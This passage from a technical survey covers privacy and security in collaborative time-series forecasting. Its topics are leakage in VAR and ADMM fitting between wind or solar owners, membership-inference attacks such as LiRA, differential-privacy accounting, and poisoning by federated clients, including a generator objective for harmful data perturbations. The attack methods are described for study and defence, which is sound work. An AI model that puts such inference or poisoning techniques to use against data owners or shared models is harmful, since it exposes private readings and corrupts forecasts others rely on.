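$$\mathbf{y}_t = \sum_{\ell=1}^{p} \mathbf{y}_{t-\ell}\,B^{(\ell)} + \boldsymbol{\varepsilon}_t ,$$

where $\mathbf{y}_t$ is the row of n readings at time t and entry (i, j) of $B^{(\ell)}$ is the weight that series i, ℓ steps ago, has in the forecast of series j. With two farms and one lag, X's equation is again $x_t = a\,x_{t-1} + b\,y_{t-1} + e_t$, and least squares finds a and b by solving

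$$\begin{pmatrix} \sum x_{t-1}^2 & \sum x_{t-1}y_{t-1} \\ \sum x_{t-1}y_{t-1} & \sum y_{t-1}^2 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} a \\ b \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} \sum x_{t-1}x_t \\ \sum y_{t-1}x_t \end{pmatrix}.$$

X can calculate $\sum x_{t-1}^2$ and $\sum x_{t-1}x_t$ by itself, and Y can calculate $\sum y_{t-1}^2$. The other two sums multiply the farms' readings hour by hour, so neither farm can calculate them alone. X therefore lacks only three numbers for its own equation, and these reveal almost nothing about a year of 8,760 readings. Y's equation needs one more sum that combines both farms' readings, $\sum x_{t-1}y_t$. The risk comes from how the farms calculate these sums.

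Many privacy methods for regression protect the inputs (covariates) and assume that every party knows the target. In a vector autoregression (VAR), both are private, and they contain almost the same numbers because the covariates are earlier values of the same series. If one party's hourly readings are 3, 5, 4, 6 and 2, then with one lag its targets are 5, 4, 6 and 2, and its covariates are 3, 5, 4 and 6. A competitor who learns the targets therefore knows every covariate except the first. Each additional lag repeats most of the readings again, as overlapping windows do.

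### Noise and secret matrices

Each farm could add random noise to its series before sharing it. Noise in a covariate weakens the estimated link. In a regression on one series with variance σ² and added noise of variance τ², the coefficient is multiplied by σ²/(σ² + τ²). Gonçalves and colleagues saw this shrinkage in simulated VARs with 20,000 time steps. In a simulation with ten owners, seven forecast better with the joint model than from their own past, but only one still did after the owners added Laplace noise, the kind most often used in differential privacy. The links between those ten series were weak even without noise, so the joint model had only a small advantage to lose.

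The solar owners fared better. With Laplace noise, the joint model became useless for 4 of the 44, or for 2 as measured by root mean squared error. The others still benefited, though less than before.

The noise probably provided very little privacy, although strong privacy would have justified that loss of accuracy. In the two-owner simulation, where readings ranged from −6 to 6, the stronger of two noise levels corresponded to a differential privacy parameter ε of 20. At that level, one changed reading could alter the probability of an output by a factor of up to e²⁰, about 485 million. The solar result and this ε come from different experiments, so neither shows both the loss of accuracy and the privacy protection on the same data.

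Multiplying the data by a secret random matrix avoids the loss of accuracy in some settings. Multiplying on the left mixes the hours, and multiplying on the right mixes the variables. If the data are split by records, each client can mix its own hours with a private matrix, and a suitable choice of matrix leaves the least-squares coefficients unchanged. Wind farms that each hold a different variable can't choose their matrices independently, because hour 7 at X has to be mixed the same way as hour 7 at Y. Both farms would need the same matrix, and anyone who knows it can undo the masking.

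If the farms multiply their data by a matrix on the right, each can use its own private matrix. However, the fitted coefficients are scrambled by all the private matrices, and the farms would have to reveal those matrices to unscramble them. Also, if the model has one lag, each private matrix is a single number, so each farm publishes its production curve multiplied by an unknown constant.

### Computing the sums securely

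Secure multi-party computation lets several parties calculate a function of their data without showing each other the data. Du, Han and Chen proposed a protocol of this kind for regression in 2004. Two owners agree on a random T × T matrix M, where T is the number of records. To calculate the product of their series x and y, they insert $MM^{-1}$ and split it into halves:

$$x^\top y = x^\top M_{\text{left}}(M^{-1})_{\text{top}}\,y + x^\top M_{\text{right}}(M^{-1})_{\text{bottom}}\,y .$$

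X sends $x^\top M_{\text{right}}$, Y sends $(M^{-1})_{\text{top}}\,y$, and each calculates one of the two terms. Y then has T/2 equations in T unknown readings, too few to solve for them.

If both parties know the target, they need no further exchange. A VAR also needs the product of X's lagged readings with Y's private target, for which the protocol uses a new matrix. X therefore sends another T/2 numbers calculated from the same readings, and Y has T equations for T unknowns. Both farms know both matrices, so the equations are linear and Y can solve them with ordinary software. Gonçalves and colleagues reach the same count for any number of lags. A third party that supplies random masks to both farms would prevent Y from recovering X's readings, provided it colludes with neither farm.

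Homomorphic encryption is usually safer. It lets a computer add encrypted numbers, or multiply them by known ones, without decrypting them. In many designs for regression, one company issues the keys and another does the calculations, so the two can read the data if they collude. Encrypting every reading also makes the method slow.

Two older designs apply cryptography to wind farms. *Privacy-Preserving Distributed Parameter Estimation for Probability Distribution of Wind Power Forecast Error* (2018) combines homomorphic sums with a private method for calculating products. *Privacy-Preserving Probabilistic Forecasting for Temporal-spatial Correlated Wind Farms* (2019) calculates products and weighted sums exactly, so the farms get the same probability distributions as pooled data would give, but it requires more communication. Both fit their models iteratively. Cryptography hides the inputs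 to each calculation, but it does not limit what a farm can infer from a long run of correct results.

### Splitting the fit with ADMM

The alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM) divides one optimisation problem into parts that the owners solve separately, while a coordinator reconciles the answers. Let $Z_i$ be owner i's lagged readings, with T rows and p columns, and $B_i$ its coefficients. The product $Z_iB_i$ is then the owner's contribution to everyone's forecasts, and all the contributions together should add up to the targets Y. In each round the coordinator sends every owner the same correction matrix $C^k$, and owner i refits its coefficients:

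$$B_i^{k+1} = \arg\min_{B}\ \tfrac{\rho}{2}\,\lVert Z_iB_i^k + C^k - Z_iB\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\lVert B\rVert_1 .$$

In words, the owner takes its last contribution, adds the correction, and finds the coefficients that come closest to the result. The last term, the LASSO penalty, sets weak coefficients to zero, and ρ controls how strongly the method enforces agreement. The owner sends back $Z_iB_i^{k+1}$. The coordinator averages all the contributions to get $A^{k+1}$ and calculates

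$$H^{k+1} = \frac{Y + \rho A^{k+1} + \rho U^k}{n+\rho}, \qquad U^{k+1} = U^k + A^{k+1} - H^{k+1},$$

and the next correction is $C^{k+1} = H^{k+1} - A^{k+1} - U^{k+1}$. H is the average contribution that would suit the targets, adjusted towards what the owners actually sent. U accumulates the remaining gap from round to round, which keeps pushing the contributions towards agreement.

In 2018, Zhang and Wang applied the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM) to wind power and presented it as a way to forecast without direct access to other sites' data. But one of the method's update formulas contains the target values. In a vector autoregression (VAR), the covariates are past values of the targets, so a coordinator that holds all the targets also has nearly all the covariates. Gonçalves and colleagues point out that each owner could mix its own targets into its message instead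 of sharing them directly.

Even then, the messages accumulate. After k rounds, owner i has sent the coordinator Tnk numbers. These depend on pnk coefficients and Tp lagged readings, so the coordinator has at least as many equations as unknowns once

$$Tnk \ge pnk + Tp, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad k \ge \frac{Tp}{Tn - pn} .$$

A competing owner sees only the correction matrices, which give it Tn numbers per round. It does not know the starting value of U (Tn numbers), the other owners' readings and targets ((n − 1)(Tp + T) numbers), or their coefficients ((n − 1)pn new numbers per round). It needs

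$$k \ge \frac{Tn + (n-1)(Tp+T)}{Tn - (n-1)pn} .$$

For a year of hourly records, T = 8,760, the formulas give the following numbers of rounds.

| Owners | Lags | Rounds until the coordinator has enough equations | Rounds until a competitor has enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 24 | 13 | 14 |
| 10 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| 44 | 3 | 1 | 5 |

The formulas count a reading again each time it reappears as a target or a lag. Counting each reading once reduces the 3 in the first row to 2. Fitting takes many more rounds than any of these figures, about 50 for the simulated VARs and about 300 for a later fit to the solar data. A longer series does not protect the owners, because each round then exposes more rows while the number of coefficients stays the same.

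But having enough equations does not guarantee a solution, because they contain products of unknown readings and unknown coefficients. Gonçalves and colleagues did not attempt a reconstruction. Their count also doesn't account for an ambiguity in scale. If a farm's readings were all twice as large and its coefficients half as large, its contributions would be identical in every round, so the coordinator can't determine the scale from the contributions alone. It can still learn the shape of the series. With one lag, every nonzero column of a farm's first message is the farm's series multiplied by a constant. With more lags, the coordinator has to separate several columns, but it knows that they are shifted copies of one series, which should leave only the scale unknown. The farm's published capacity would give a good estimate of the scale.

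Adding noise to the coefficients does not prevent this, because the message is still a combination of the same lagged readings. Gonçalves and colleagues claim that adding noise to the message itself fails in the same way, but that step of their proof uses an inverse of $Z_i$, which has none because it has thousands of rows and only a few columns. Fresh noise on every entry adds as many unknowns as equations, so comparing the number of each no longer predicts a breach. Once the fit settles, however, successive messages hardly differ, so a competitor may be able to average the noise away unless the owners increase it to allow for the number of rounds.

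### Masks that no owner knows

Gonçalves, Bessa and Pinson (2021), in *Privacy-preserving Distributed Learning for Renewable Energy Forecasting*, solved the problem of the shared matrix by having each owner secretly choose one factor of $M = M_1M_2\cdots M_n$, so nobody knows $M$. To mask its data, owner $i$ adds random columns, scrambles them together with the real ones, and sends the result around the group for each owner to multiply by its own factor. Owner $i$ then removes the scrambling and keeps $MZ_i$. A second private matrix hides owner $i$'s coefficients.

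ADMM then runs on the masked data. The method uses a general M because an orthogonal one, whose transpose is its inverse, would make $(MY)^\top(MY)$ equal to $Y^\top Y$ and reveal how all the series correlate. An orthogonal M would have simplified the algebra, whereas with a general M the owners use a separate procedure to obtain the terms that involve its inverse. Each owner can convert its own coefficients back, and the converted coefficients are identical to those of an unprotected fit.

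In a simulation with the Évora data, the protected model's one-hour-ahead error (root mean squared error divided by mean output) was 0.236, which was 8.4 percent lower than the 0.258 of a model that used only each owner's own past data. Six hours ahead, the improvement was only 0.9 percent. The protection did not reduce accuracy, but it added communication and computing time. Masking took 65 seconds, and each of the roughly 300 rounds took about 0.05 seconds.

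The protocol is designed to prevent both breaches during fitting, through repeated products and through repeated ADMM messages. The argument for its security is again based on a count, this time showing that an attacker has fewer equations than unknowns. The attacker therefore can't solve for every reading, but could still estimate the readings well, because much of a solar installation's output is predictable from the position of the sun. The count also covers only a single fit, whereas owners who refit every month on the latest year of data would send newly masked versions of mostly the same readings.

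Owners can also collude by pooling what they know about M. By the paper's formulas, with 10,000 records and five lags, 20 colluding owners would have enough equations to recover it. A consortium of ten farms is safe from this attack, but a scheme with hundreds of rooftop installations may be vulnerable.

The protocol does not extend to the neural networks that gradient inversion targets. ReLU neurons are one obstacle, because setting negative values to zero after mixing the hours gives a different result from doing so before. Gonçalves and colleagues expect recurrent networks to require significant changes to the protocol.

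### Leaks while forecasting

Masking during training does not protect the exchange at forecasting time. *From Euclidean to Graph-Structured Data* (2026), a survey of collaborative learning, treats this exchange as part of any model split by variables. In the one-lag model, Y must send $b\,y_t$ to X every hour. If X knows $b$, it can divide by $b$ to recover the reading $y_t$. Some encrypted protocols make this possible by giving all owners the complete set of coefficients at the end of training.

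Adding more lags gives limited protection. With p consecutive lags and known coefficients, X has h equations after h hours and lacks h + p readings, so it needs to guess only the first p to work out the rest. For solar power, zero readings at night can make even this guess unnecessary. Gonçalves and colleagues describe a model with lags of 1, 2 and 24 hours. At the first hour of daylight, the two most recent readings are zero everywhere, so an owner's message is one coefficient multiplied by one reading from the previous day.

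The 2021 protocol keeps b with Y, which prevents the division. But if Y sends $b\,y_t$ in the clear, X still receives Y's production curve multiplied by an unknown factor, as it would from a masking matrix with a single entry. Gonçalves and colleagues suggest online learning for cases where competitors know some past values. Online learning keeps updating the coefficients, which would also make a constant scale harder to infer, but if b changed slowly, the shape of each day's curve would stay largely intact.

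*Private Vertical Federated Inference for Time-Series* (2026) covers a related case. It divides a series by time steps, so one client may hold the earlier part of an input and another the later part. It compares its method with running the whole model under secure multi-party computation, and with running local models first and using secure computation for the rest. Wind farms hold simultaneous readings of different series, so this comparison does not show whether their hourly messages would be safe. *PiXTime* (2026) deals with nodes that record different variables at different intervals, which standard averaging can't combine. Solving this model-fitting problem does not close any of the breaches above.

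### Selling data instead of hiding it

Owners may decline to take part even if their data stay private. In the 2021 solar experiment, some owners improved their competitors' forecasts without getting better forecasts themselves. Data markets would pay such owners. *Regression Markets and Application to Energy Forecasting* (Pinson, Han and Kazempour, 2021) describes a market in which a buyer posts a forecasting task, other owners supply covariates, and a platform fits the model and pays the suppliers according to how much their data reduce the error.

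The payments use Shapley values, which average a seller's marginal contribution over every order in which the sellers could join. Suppose the buyer's error is 10 with only its own data, 8 with data from either of two neighbouring farms, and 7 with data from both. Each farm reduces the error by 2 if it joins first and by 1 if it joins second, so the platform credits each with 1.5. Neighbouring farms often supply overlapping information, and this rule avoids paying for it twice.

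The market keeps competitors from seeing each other's data, but the platform receives all of it, so it is essentially the trusted central party that many owners refuse, except that owners are paid. Pinson and colleagues assume that owners will share their data if they are paid, and leave privacy to methods that others could add. *Bayesian Regression Markets* (2023) tests a related market on simulated hourly solar data for six countries. That test concerns the data's value to forecasters and can't show whether real competitors would hand over their records.

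In *Probabilistic Prediction Markets with Intermittent Contributions* (2025), the sellers supply forecasts instead of data, so the operator does not need their raw readings and the sellers do not exchange hundreds of rounds of fitting results. The market weights the forecasts by past performance and continues to work when a seller drops out. How much a forecast reveals about the seller's data depends on how the seller made it. If a seller predicts the buyer's output by scaling its own latest reading, it is again sending $b\,y_t$.

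## Detecting whose data was used, and the limits set by differential privacy

An attacker who never sees an update can still use the finished model for membership inference, which tests whether data the attacker already holds was in the training set. With time series, the attacker can test for a particular window or a particular person's series. Learning that a person's series was used can be sensitive in itself, for example if a hospital trained the model only on patients with epilepsy. A household could use the same test to check whether a supplier trained on its readings without permission.

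Models usually forecast their training data better than new data, and attackers use this difference to infer whose data was used. But a small error is weak evidence on its own, because some data, such as the electricity load of an empty house, is easy to forecast even for a model that never trained on it. The attacker therefore has to estimate how large the error on a given time window would be if the model had not trained on it.

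### The likelihood-ratio attack

Carlini and colleagues developed the likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA) for classifiers in 2022. The attacker begins by training several dozen shadow models, which copy the target model's architecture and training method. Each shadow model gets a random half of the candidate data, so about half of them train on any given window. The attacker then has every shadow model forecast the window and sorts the errors into two groups, depending on whether the model trained on it. The mean μ and standard deviation σ of each group define a normal distribution. Finally, the attacker asks the target model for its own forecast, measures the error s, and computes

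$$\Lambda = \frac{p(s \mid \mu_{\text{in}}, \sigma_{\text{in}})}{p(s \mid \mu_{\text{out}}, \sigma_{\text{out}})} .$$

Suppose the errors average 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.02 for models trained on the window, and 0.16 with a standard deviation of 0.03 for the others. If the target model's error is 0.11, Λ is 5.3 and the window was probably in the training set. If the error is 0.15, Λ is 0.07 and the window probably was not in the set. For the empty house, the two distributions nearly coincide, so Λ stays close to 1 and the attacker learns almost nothing.

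An attack could detect all the training data by flagging everything. Researchers therefore fix the false-alarm rate, the share of outside data that the attack wrongly flags, and report the share of training data it detects at that rate. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent, random guessing would detect 0.1 percent of the training data.

### Attacks on forecasting models

*Privacy Risks in Time Series Forecasting* (Johansson, Olsson and colleagues, 2025) adapts LiRA to models that return a whole series. The error measures it uses include squared error, absolute error, and differences in trend and seasonal pattern. A multi-signal version combines six such measures and treats them as independent, because 64 shadow models are too few to estimate how the measures correlate.

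They also designed the Deep Time Series (DTS) attack, which does not need hand-picked measures. The attacker collects forecasts from the shadow models, labels each by whether the model trained on that window, and trains a neural network to predict the label from the forecast and the true values.

The experiments used brain recordings (EEG) from an American hospital and electricity load data from Portugal. Each run drew 100 individuals: 20 for training the target model, 20 for deciding when to stop training, 20 as outsiders, and 40 whose data the attacker could use freely. Every series had 15,000 readings (one minute of EEG or 625 days of hourly load), which gave 14,881 windows, each with 100 observations and 20 targets. The target models were a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a type of recurrent network, and N-HiTS, a newer network that combines forecasts at several time resolutions.

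The table shows the result of the most successful attack in each case, averaged over five runs. RMIA is an existing attack that compares the tested window with randomly drawn ones. In the last column, the attacker trained the shadow models only on other people's data.

| Data and model | Windows detected at 0.1% false alarms | People detected with no false alarms | People detected, shadow models trained on others only |
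|---|---|---|---|
| EEG, N-HiTS | 23.3% (DTS) | 100% (LiRA, RMIA) | 42% (RMIA) |
| EEG, LSTM | 3.8% (multi-signal LiRA) | 41% (RMIA) | 19% (RMIA) |
| Electricity, N-HiTS | 6.7% (DTS) | 73% (RMIA) | 13% (DTS) |
| Electricity, LSTM | 4.8% (DTS) | 38% (LiRA) | 9% (LiRA, DTS) |

It is much easier to detect whose data was used in training than to detect individual windows of data. With its best single measure, LiRA detected 7.4 percent of the EEG windows used to train N-HiTS but identified all 20 people in every run. N-HiTS leaked more than the LSTM but was also more accurate, with a mean absolute error of 61 on unseen electricity series, against 74 for the LSTM. An owner who chose the LSTM for privacy would therefore get less accurate forecasts.

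The last column is the better guide to what an outside attacker could do, because the higher figures require the attacker to train shadow models on the same people whose membership is in question. Johansson and colleagues attribute the unusually large gap to the small and varied group of people, since models trained on 40 people are a poor guide to how a model behaves on another person's data.

The detection rates for people are also imprecise. There were no false alarms among the 20 outsiders tested, but with so few, the true false-alarm rate could be above 10 percent. The 73 percent rate for electricity has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points across runs. These results also may not apply to homes. Johansson and colleagues call the Portuguese consumers households, but they kept only those with an average load of at least 50 kilowatts. A home that uses 4,000 kilowatt-hours a year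 averages less than half a kilowatt, so the series probably come from businesses or whole buildings.

Detection became harder as the training set grew from 10 people to 40, so a network of thousands of meters should leak less about each household than these experiments suggest. A consortium of ten institutes is close to the conditions in these experiments. Longer forecasts made individual windows easier to detect, presumably because they give the attacker more values to compare.

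### Why many weak clues identify a person

To test a person, Johansson and colleagues multiply the scores of all that person's windows, which is the same as adding their logarithms. Suppose log Λ averages +0.02 for training windows and −0.02 for others, each with a standard deviation of 0.2. One window is almost useless because the averages are only a fifth of a standard deviation apart. Over n independent windows, the gap between the average totals grows in proportion to n, but the spread of each total grows only in proportion to √n. With 900 windows, the gap is 36 and the spread is 6, so the totals are six standard deviations apart on average and hardly overlap.

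Real windows overlap, so they are not independent. A series of 15,000 readings contains only 125 non-overlapping windows of 120 readings, which would put the two cases 2.2 standard deviations apart, still much further than a single window would. In the EEG experiments, a small fraction of a person's windows was enough for strong results.

The figures for single windows also depend on this accumulation. Johansson and colleagues put each person's series entirely inside or outside the training set, so a model that had trained on one window had also trained on 14,880 others from the same person. Adding one window alone would presumably have a much smaller effect.

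These attacks need only the finished model's forecasts and knowledge of how the owner trained it, so they don't depend on federated training. Federated training mainly lets more people attempt them, because every client can query the global model as often as it likes and collects many versions of it over several rounds. The server already knows which clients took part, so it only has to infer whether particular windows were in the training data.

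### A limit that holds for every attack

Someone may always invent a better attack than the ones researchers have tested. Differential privacy sets a limit that holds for all of them. Let M be a randomised training procedure, and let D and D′ be neighbouring datasets, meaning that they differ in one unit of data. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for all such pairs and every set O of possible results,

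$$\Pr[M(D) \in O] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in O] + \delta .$$

A small ε means that the data unit hardly changes the probability of any result. The δ allows for a small probability that this limit fails.

The definition directly limits membership inference. If O contains all the models for which an attacker would answer "yes, it was in the training set", the left side is the detection rate, and the probability on the right is the false-alarm rate. With ε = 1 and 0.1 percent false alarms, no attack can detect more than 0.27 percent of the series used in training, plus δ. The 6.7 percent that DTS detected on the electricity data at the same false-alarm rate would be impossible with an ε below about 4.2 and a negligible δ. The unit of protection here is a person's whole series, because the whole series was either in or out of training.

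Differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD) is the standard way to train a neural network with such a guarantee. At each step it computes a separate gradient $g_i$ for each of the B windows in a batch, shortens any gradient longer than a limit C, and adds Gaussian noise in proportion to C:

$$\tilde g = \frac{1}{B}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{B}\frac{g_i}{\max(1,\ \lVert g_i\rVert_2 / C)} + \mathcal{N}(0,\ \sigma^2 C^2 I)\right).$$

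Clipping with C = 1 shortens the gradient (3, 4), which has length 5, to (0.6, 0.8). Clipping is necessary because the gradient of a squared error can be arbitrarily long, and noise of a fixed size can hide only a contribution of limited size. It affects unusual days most because they produce the largest errors. These are the days that gradient inversion exposes most, but they may also be the demand peaks that a grid operator most needs to forecast.

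Each training step reveals a little more about the data, so ε grows with the number of steps. Drawing batches at random slows this growth, because a step that doesn't use a window can't reveal anything about it.

Johansson and colleagues trained N-HiTS on the electricity data with DP-SGD. With C = 10 and σ = 1, the share of windows that DTS detected fell from 7.1 to 3.3 percent, while the mean absolute error rose by 19 percent. Clipping alone lowered detection to 5.7 percent. They give no ε for these settings and tested only single windows, so it is unknown how much the noise would protect a person.

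In federated training, the amount of noise also depends on who adds it. If the clients trust the server, it can add noise once, to the sum of their updates. If they don't, each client has to add enough noise to hide its own update. The noise in the average of K clients' updates is then √K times as large, or about 32 times for 1,000 clients.

### A window, a reading or a household

The definition of differential privacy does not specify what counts as one unit of data. In ordinary DP-SGD, the unit is one training example, which may be a single photograph in a photo collection. For time series, each example is a window that overlaps with other windows.

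If quarter-hourly readings are divided into rolling windows of 192 steps, with one day of observations and one day of targets, nearly every reading occurs in 192 windows. If the guarantee for replacing one window is ε = 0.1, each replacement can multiply the probability of a result by up to e^0.1. Changing one reading changes all 192 windows, so it can multiply that probability by up to e^19.2, or about 218 million. This argument, called group privacy, turns an ε of 0.1 per window into 19.2 per reading. It also multiplies δ by about two billion, so a δ of one in a million per window would exceed 1 per reading, and the guarantee would provide no protection.

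The table extends this calculation to a household with one year of readings.

| Unit of protection | Windows it affects | ε by group privacy | What a small ε for this unit would still leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| One window | 1 | 0.1 | The same readings in overlapping windows |
| One reading | 192 | 19.2 | Any activity longer than 15 minutes |
| One day of readings | 287 | 28.7 | Habits that recur from day to day |
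| The client's whole series | 34,849 | 3,484.9 | Only what the model would reveal without this client |

Group privacy assumes the worst case. *Privacy Amplification by Structured Subsampling for Deep Differentially Private Time Series Forecasting* (Schuchardt, Dalirrooyfard and colleagues, 2025) instead calculates the privacy loss from the way forecasting software draws its windows. It shows that the usual accounting for DP-SGD underestimates this loss because it treats windows as unrelated, while earlier work overestimated it by assuming that every window contains the sensitive reading.

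Their remedy is to draw only one random window from each series per pass over the data. For a series of length L, the probability that this window contains a particular reading is

$$r = \frac{H+F}{L-F+1}.$$

For a year of hourly readings with H = F = 24, r is 48/8,737, or 0.55 percent, so most passes reveal nothing about that reading. A client that goes through all its windows uses the reading 48 times per pass. Schuchardt and colleagues prove that, for a single pass, drawing one window from each of many series is more private than drawing many windows from a few.

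With this accounting, a model can protect a single reading and still forecast fairly accurately. In a test on road traffic, the best model's error without privacy was 0.124, measured by a score for probabilistic forecasts. It rose to 0.145 at ε = 1 and to 0.157 at ε = 0.5, with δ at one in ten million. A forecast that simply repeats the seasonal pattern scored 0.251. But the model was trained centrally, and part of the protection comes from randomly choosing which series to use. In federated training, a server operator who sees each client's update knows which series were chosen, so only the client's secret choice of window adds this kind of protection against the operator.

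Schuchardt and colleagues also extend the guarantee to w readings, either consecutive or spread over the series. For daily patient counts at a hospital, protecting 14 consecutive days would cover one stay of up to two weeks, while protecting any 14 days would also cover several shorter visits. Private training doesn't protect the input to a later forecast, so anyone who sees the forecast for a particular home may learn about the recent readings that went into it.

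To protect all of its data, a client can clip its complete update instead of each window's gradient. Overlap between windows then doesn't matter, because the limit covers everything the client contributes. Only this kind of guarantee directly limits attacks that test whether a person's data was used. The accuracy lost to noise depends on the number of clients. In a plain average, one of 10,000 meters contributes a ten-thousandth of the result, which a little noise can hide, but one of ten weather institutes contributes a tenth, which takes much more noise to hide.

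### Protecting the shocks that drive a series

Another difficulty is that a change in one reading usually comes with changes in others. If a factory had closed for a day, its electricity use on later days might have been different too. *Private Federated Learning for High-dimensional Time Series* (Chen and Zhu, 2026) therefore defines neighbouring datasets by the shocks, the random errors that drive a vector autoregression.

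In the simplest case, $x_t = 0.8\,x_{t-1} + e_t$, raising one shock $e_t$ by 1 raises $x_t$ by 1, $x_{t+1}$ by 0.8, $x_{t+2}$ by 0.64 and so on, a total of 5. Two datasets are neighbours if their shocks differ at only one point in time, even if every later reading differs. The shocks may differ only in series the clients have marked as sensitive, which might include electricity sales but not published unemployment figures. Marking fewer series reduces the noise required.

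Unlike the wind farms, each client here holds all the variables for its own region. Each client's coefficients are the sum of a matrix that all clients share and a sparse matrix of its own deviations. To estimate the shared matrix, each client adds Gaussian noise to its gradient in every round, and the server averages the noisy gradients. Each client then estimates its deviations locally and sends nothing, so this step needs no noise.

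Chen and Zhu prove that, with high probability, the error in the shared matrix stays below the sum of three terms, up to a constant factor:

- The statistical error shrinks with the square root of the total number of observations.
- The error from heterogeneity grows with the clients' deviations from the shared matrix, and longer series do not reduce it.
- The privacy error is inversely proportional to ε and grows with the number of sensitive series. For a fixed number of clients, it shrinks roughly in proportion to the total number of observations.

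The privacy error shrinks faster than the statistical error, so privacy adds relatively little error when the series are long. Estimating the deviations locally adds an error that depends on each client's own data, and having more clients does not reduce it.

The definition does not protect shocks to series that are not marked as sensitive, although these may reveal the sensitive ones. If retail sales and electricity use respond to the same events, an attacker can estimate one from the other. A disruption that brings new shocks for six months gets a much weaker guarantee than a single shock, and the definition does not cover a client's participation as a whole. The procedure also has a gap, because it starts from an estimate that the client with the most data computes from its own records without adding noise.

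Chen and Zhu tested the method on monthly electricity and economic data from five American states, with 44 observations each. Their theoretical noise level depends on constants that are unknown in practice, so they used a simpler formula based only on ε and δ. The stated privacy levels are therefore nominal. Their δ of 0.05 or 0.01 is also far larger than the one in ten million that Schuchardt and colleagues used.

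Without noise, the federated method had an average forecast error of 0.914. The error rose to 0.933 with ε = 0.2 and δ = 0.05, and to 1.013 with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01. The best method that used only each state's own data had an error of 0.977, so at the stricter setting the states would have done better on their own. Quarterly data from eight countries gave the same ranking. The federated method's error was 1.418 without noise, 1.429 at the looser setting and 1.639 at the stricter one, compared with 1.469 for the best local method.

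### What differential privacy costs elsewhere

Results in other experiments ranged from total failure to an apparent gain. *Differentially private federated learning for localized control of infectious disease dynamics* (2025) forecasts county-level infections for March 2022. Without differential privacy, the mean absolute percentage error was 16.36 percent. The forecasts were usable down to an ε of about 1, but under stricter privacy they varied widely between runs, and in one setting the error exceeded 13,000 percent. In *Federated Learning for Financial Forecasting* (2025), which used S&P 500 data, a federated model with strong noise did worse than both locally and centrally trained models.

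Sharma and colleagues found that adding noise reduced error when they adapted a foundation model to Indian commodity prices. Without noise, federated training produced an error of 134.73 percent, worse than the model they started from. The error was 90.41 percent with ε = 8 and 88.64 percent with ε = 3, and was lowest with ε = 5. They conclude that privacy and accuracy need not conflict, because noise keeps the model from fitting its training data too closely.

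That explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not show that privacy can be added without losing accuracy. The model without noise was badly overfitted, and ordinary remedies such as stopping training earlier might have helped as much or more. Sharma and colleagues also state ε per round, so the guarantee for the whole training run is weaker than the one for each round.

### Averaging similar series

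Microaggregation alters the data before training instead of adding noise to the gradients. In *Privacy-Enhancing Federated Time-Series Forecasting*, Gupta and Torra (2025) consider clients that each hold several series, such as one for each apartment in a building. Each client sorts its series into groups of at least k similar ones, replaces every series with its group's average, and trains on the averages. This makes the altered data k-anonymous, meaning that nobody can distinguish a series in it from at least k − 1 others.

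Unlike a differential privacy guarantee, this protection depends on what the attacker already knows. In a group of two, a neighbour who sees the average can work out the other series exactly, just as one of two institutes training together can recover the other's weights. If all the apartments in a group are empty in August, the average shows that too. The method doesn't work for a single smart meter, because there is no other series to average with. Gupta and Torra did not test any attacks, and they cite earlier work showing that aggregated smart-grid data can still be unsafe.

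Gupta and Torra describe the accuracy as comparable to that of central training. That is fair for share prices, where a central LSTM had a mean absolute error of 0.208 and the federated versions ranged from 0.175 to 0.272, but not for electricity, where a convolutional model's error rose from 0.0012 to between 0.10 and 0.18. The cause of this rise is unclear, because the federated models trained for 3 rounds and the central ones for 40, and there was no federated model without averaging. The convolutional model's error on the electricity data fell as k rose from 2 to 12. Gupta and Torra attribute this to smoothing, which removes extreme values. If they averaged the test series too, the task also became easier.

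In *Forecasting Anonymized Electricity Load Profiles* (2025), microaggregation had little effect on one-hour-ahead forecasts of total load, as expected, because replacing each series with its group's average leaves the total unchanged. A supplier that buys electricity for a whole district could therefore use such data with little loss. The data would be less suitable for controlling a home battery, which requires predicting one household's evening peak, because averaging removes much of what distinguishes that household.

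## Poisoning by participants

A malicious client can also change the forecasts everyone else receives. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) distinguishes poisoning, which happens during training, from evasion, which alters the input to a trained model without changing the model itself. Imgrund and colleagues used evasion when they gave GenCast false satellite readings. Poisoning lasts longer because the model stays wrong until someone retrains it.

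Data poisoning corrupts the client's training examples. It requires only access to the stored records, but the attacker can send only updates that some dataset could have produced. Model poisoning alters the update itself, so the attacker can send any numbers, but must control the client's software or its connection. According to the survey *Achieving Security and Privacy in Federated Learning Systems* (2020), earlier research found that a single, heavily restricted client is enough for model poisoning. That research concerned classifiers and assumed that all clients' data followed the same distribution, which is rarely true of households or weather stations.

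Attackers also have different goals. In an untargeted attack, they try to make the forecasts worse in any way they can. In a targeted attack, such as a backdoor, they try to produce a particular error, like forecasts that are too low or wrong in one region.

### Untargeted attacks on load forecasts

Manzoor simulated untargeted model poisoning with hourly electricity data from five homes in British Columbia, where most readings were between 0 and 5 kWh. After 20 rounds without an attack, the mean absolute error was 0.076 kWh. In the attacks, one of the five clients altered its weights in every round. The error rose to 0.088 kWh when the client multiplied its weights by a random factor, 0.124 kWh when it replaced them with random values, 0.190 kWh when it reversed their signs, and 0.270 kWh when it added Gaussian noise to them.

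If all five clients have roughly the same weights w and one reverses the signs of its weights, the server's average becomes (4w − w)/5 = 0.6w, so every weight in the global model shrinks by 40 percent. The damage from noise depends on how much the client adds, and Manzoor considers the noise attack relatively easy to detect.

Sievers and colleagues tested data poisoning on forecasts for buildings. Their attacker adds a perturbation ε to the past energy readings x and leaves the targets y unchanged. In one version ε is random noise. In the other, a second neural network, the generator, learns which perturbations do the most harm by minimising

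$$-\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\lVert y - f(x+\varepsilon)\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\lVert\varepsilon\rVert_2^2 .$$

Here D is the attacker's dataset and f is a surrogate, a model that behaves roughly like the global one. The first term rewards large forecast errors, and the second discourages large changes to the readings. A client can easily obtain a surrogate because the server sends the client the global model in every round.

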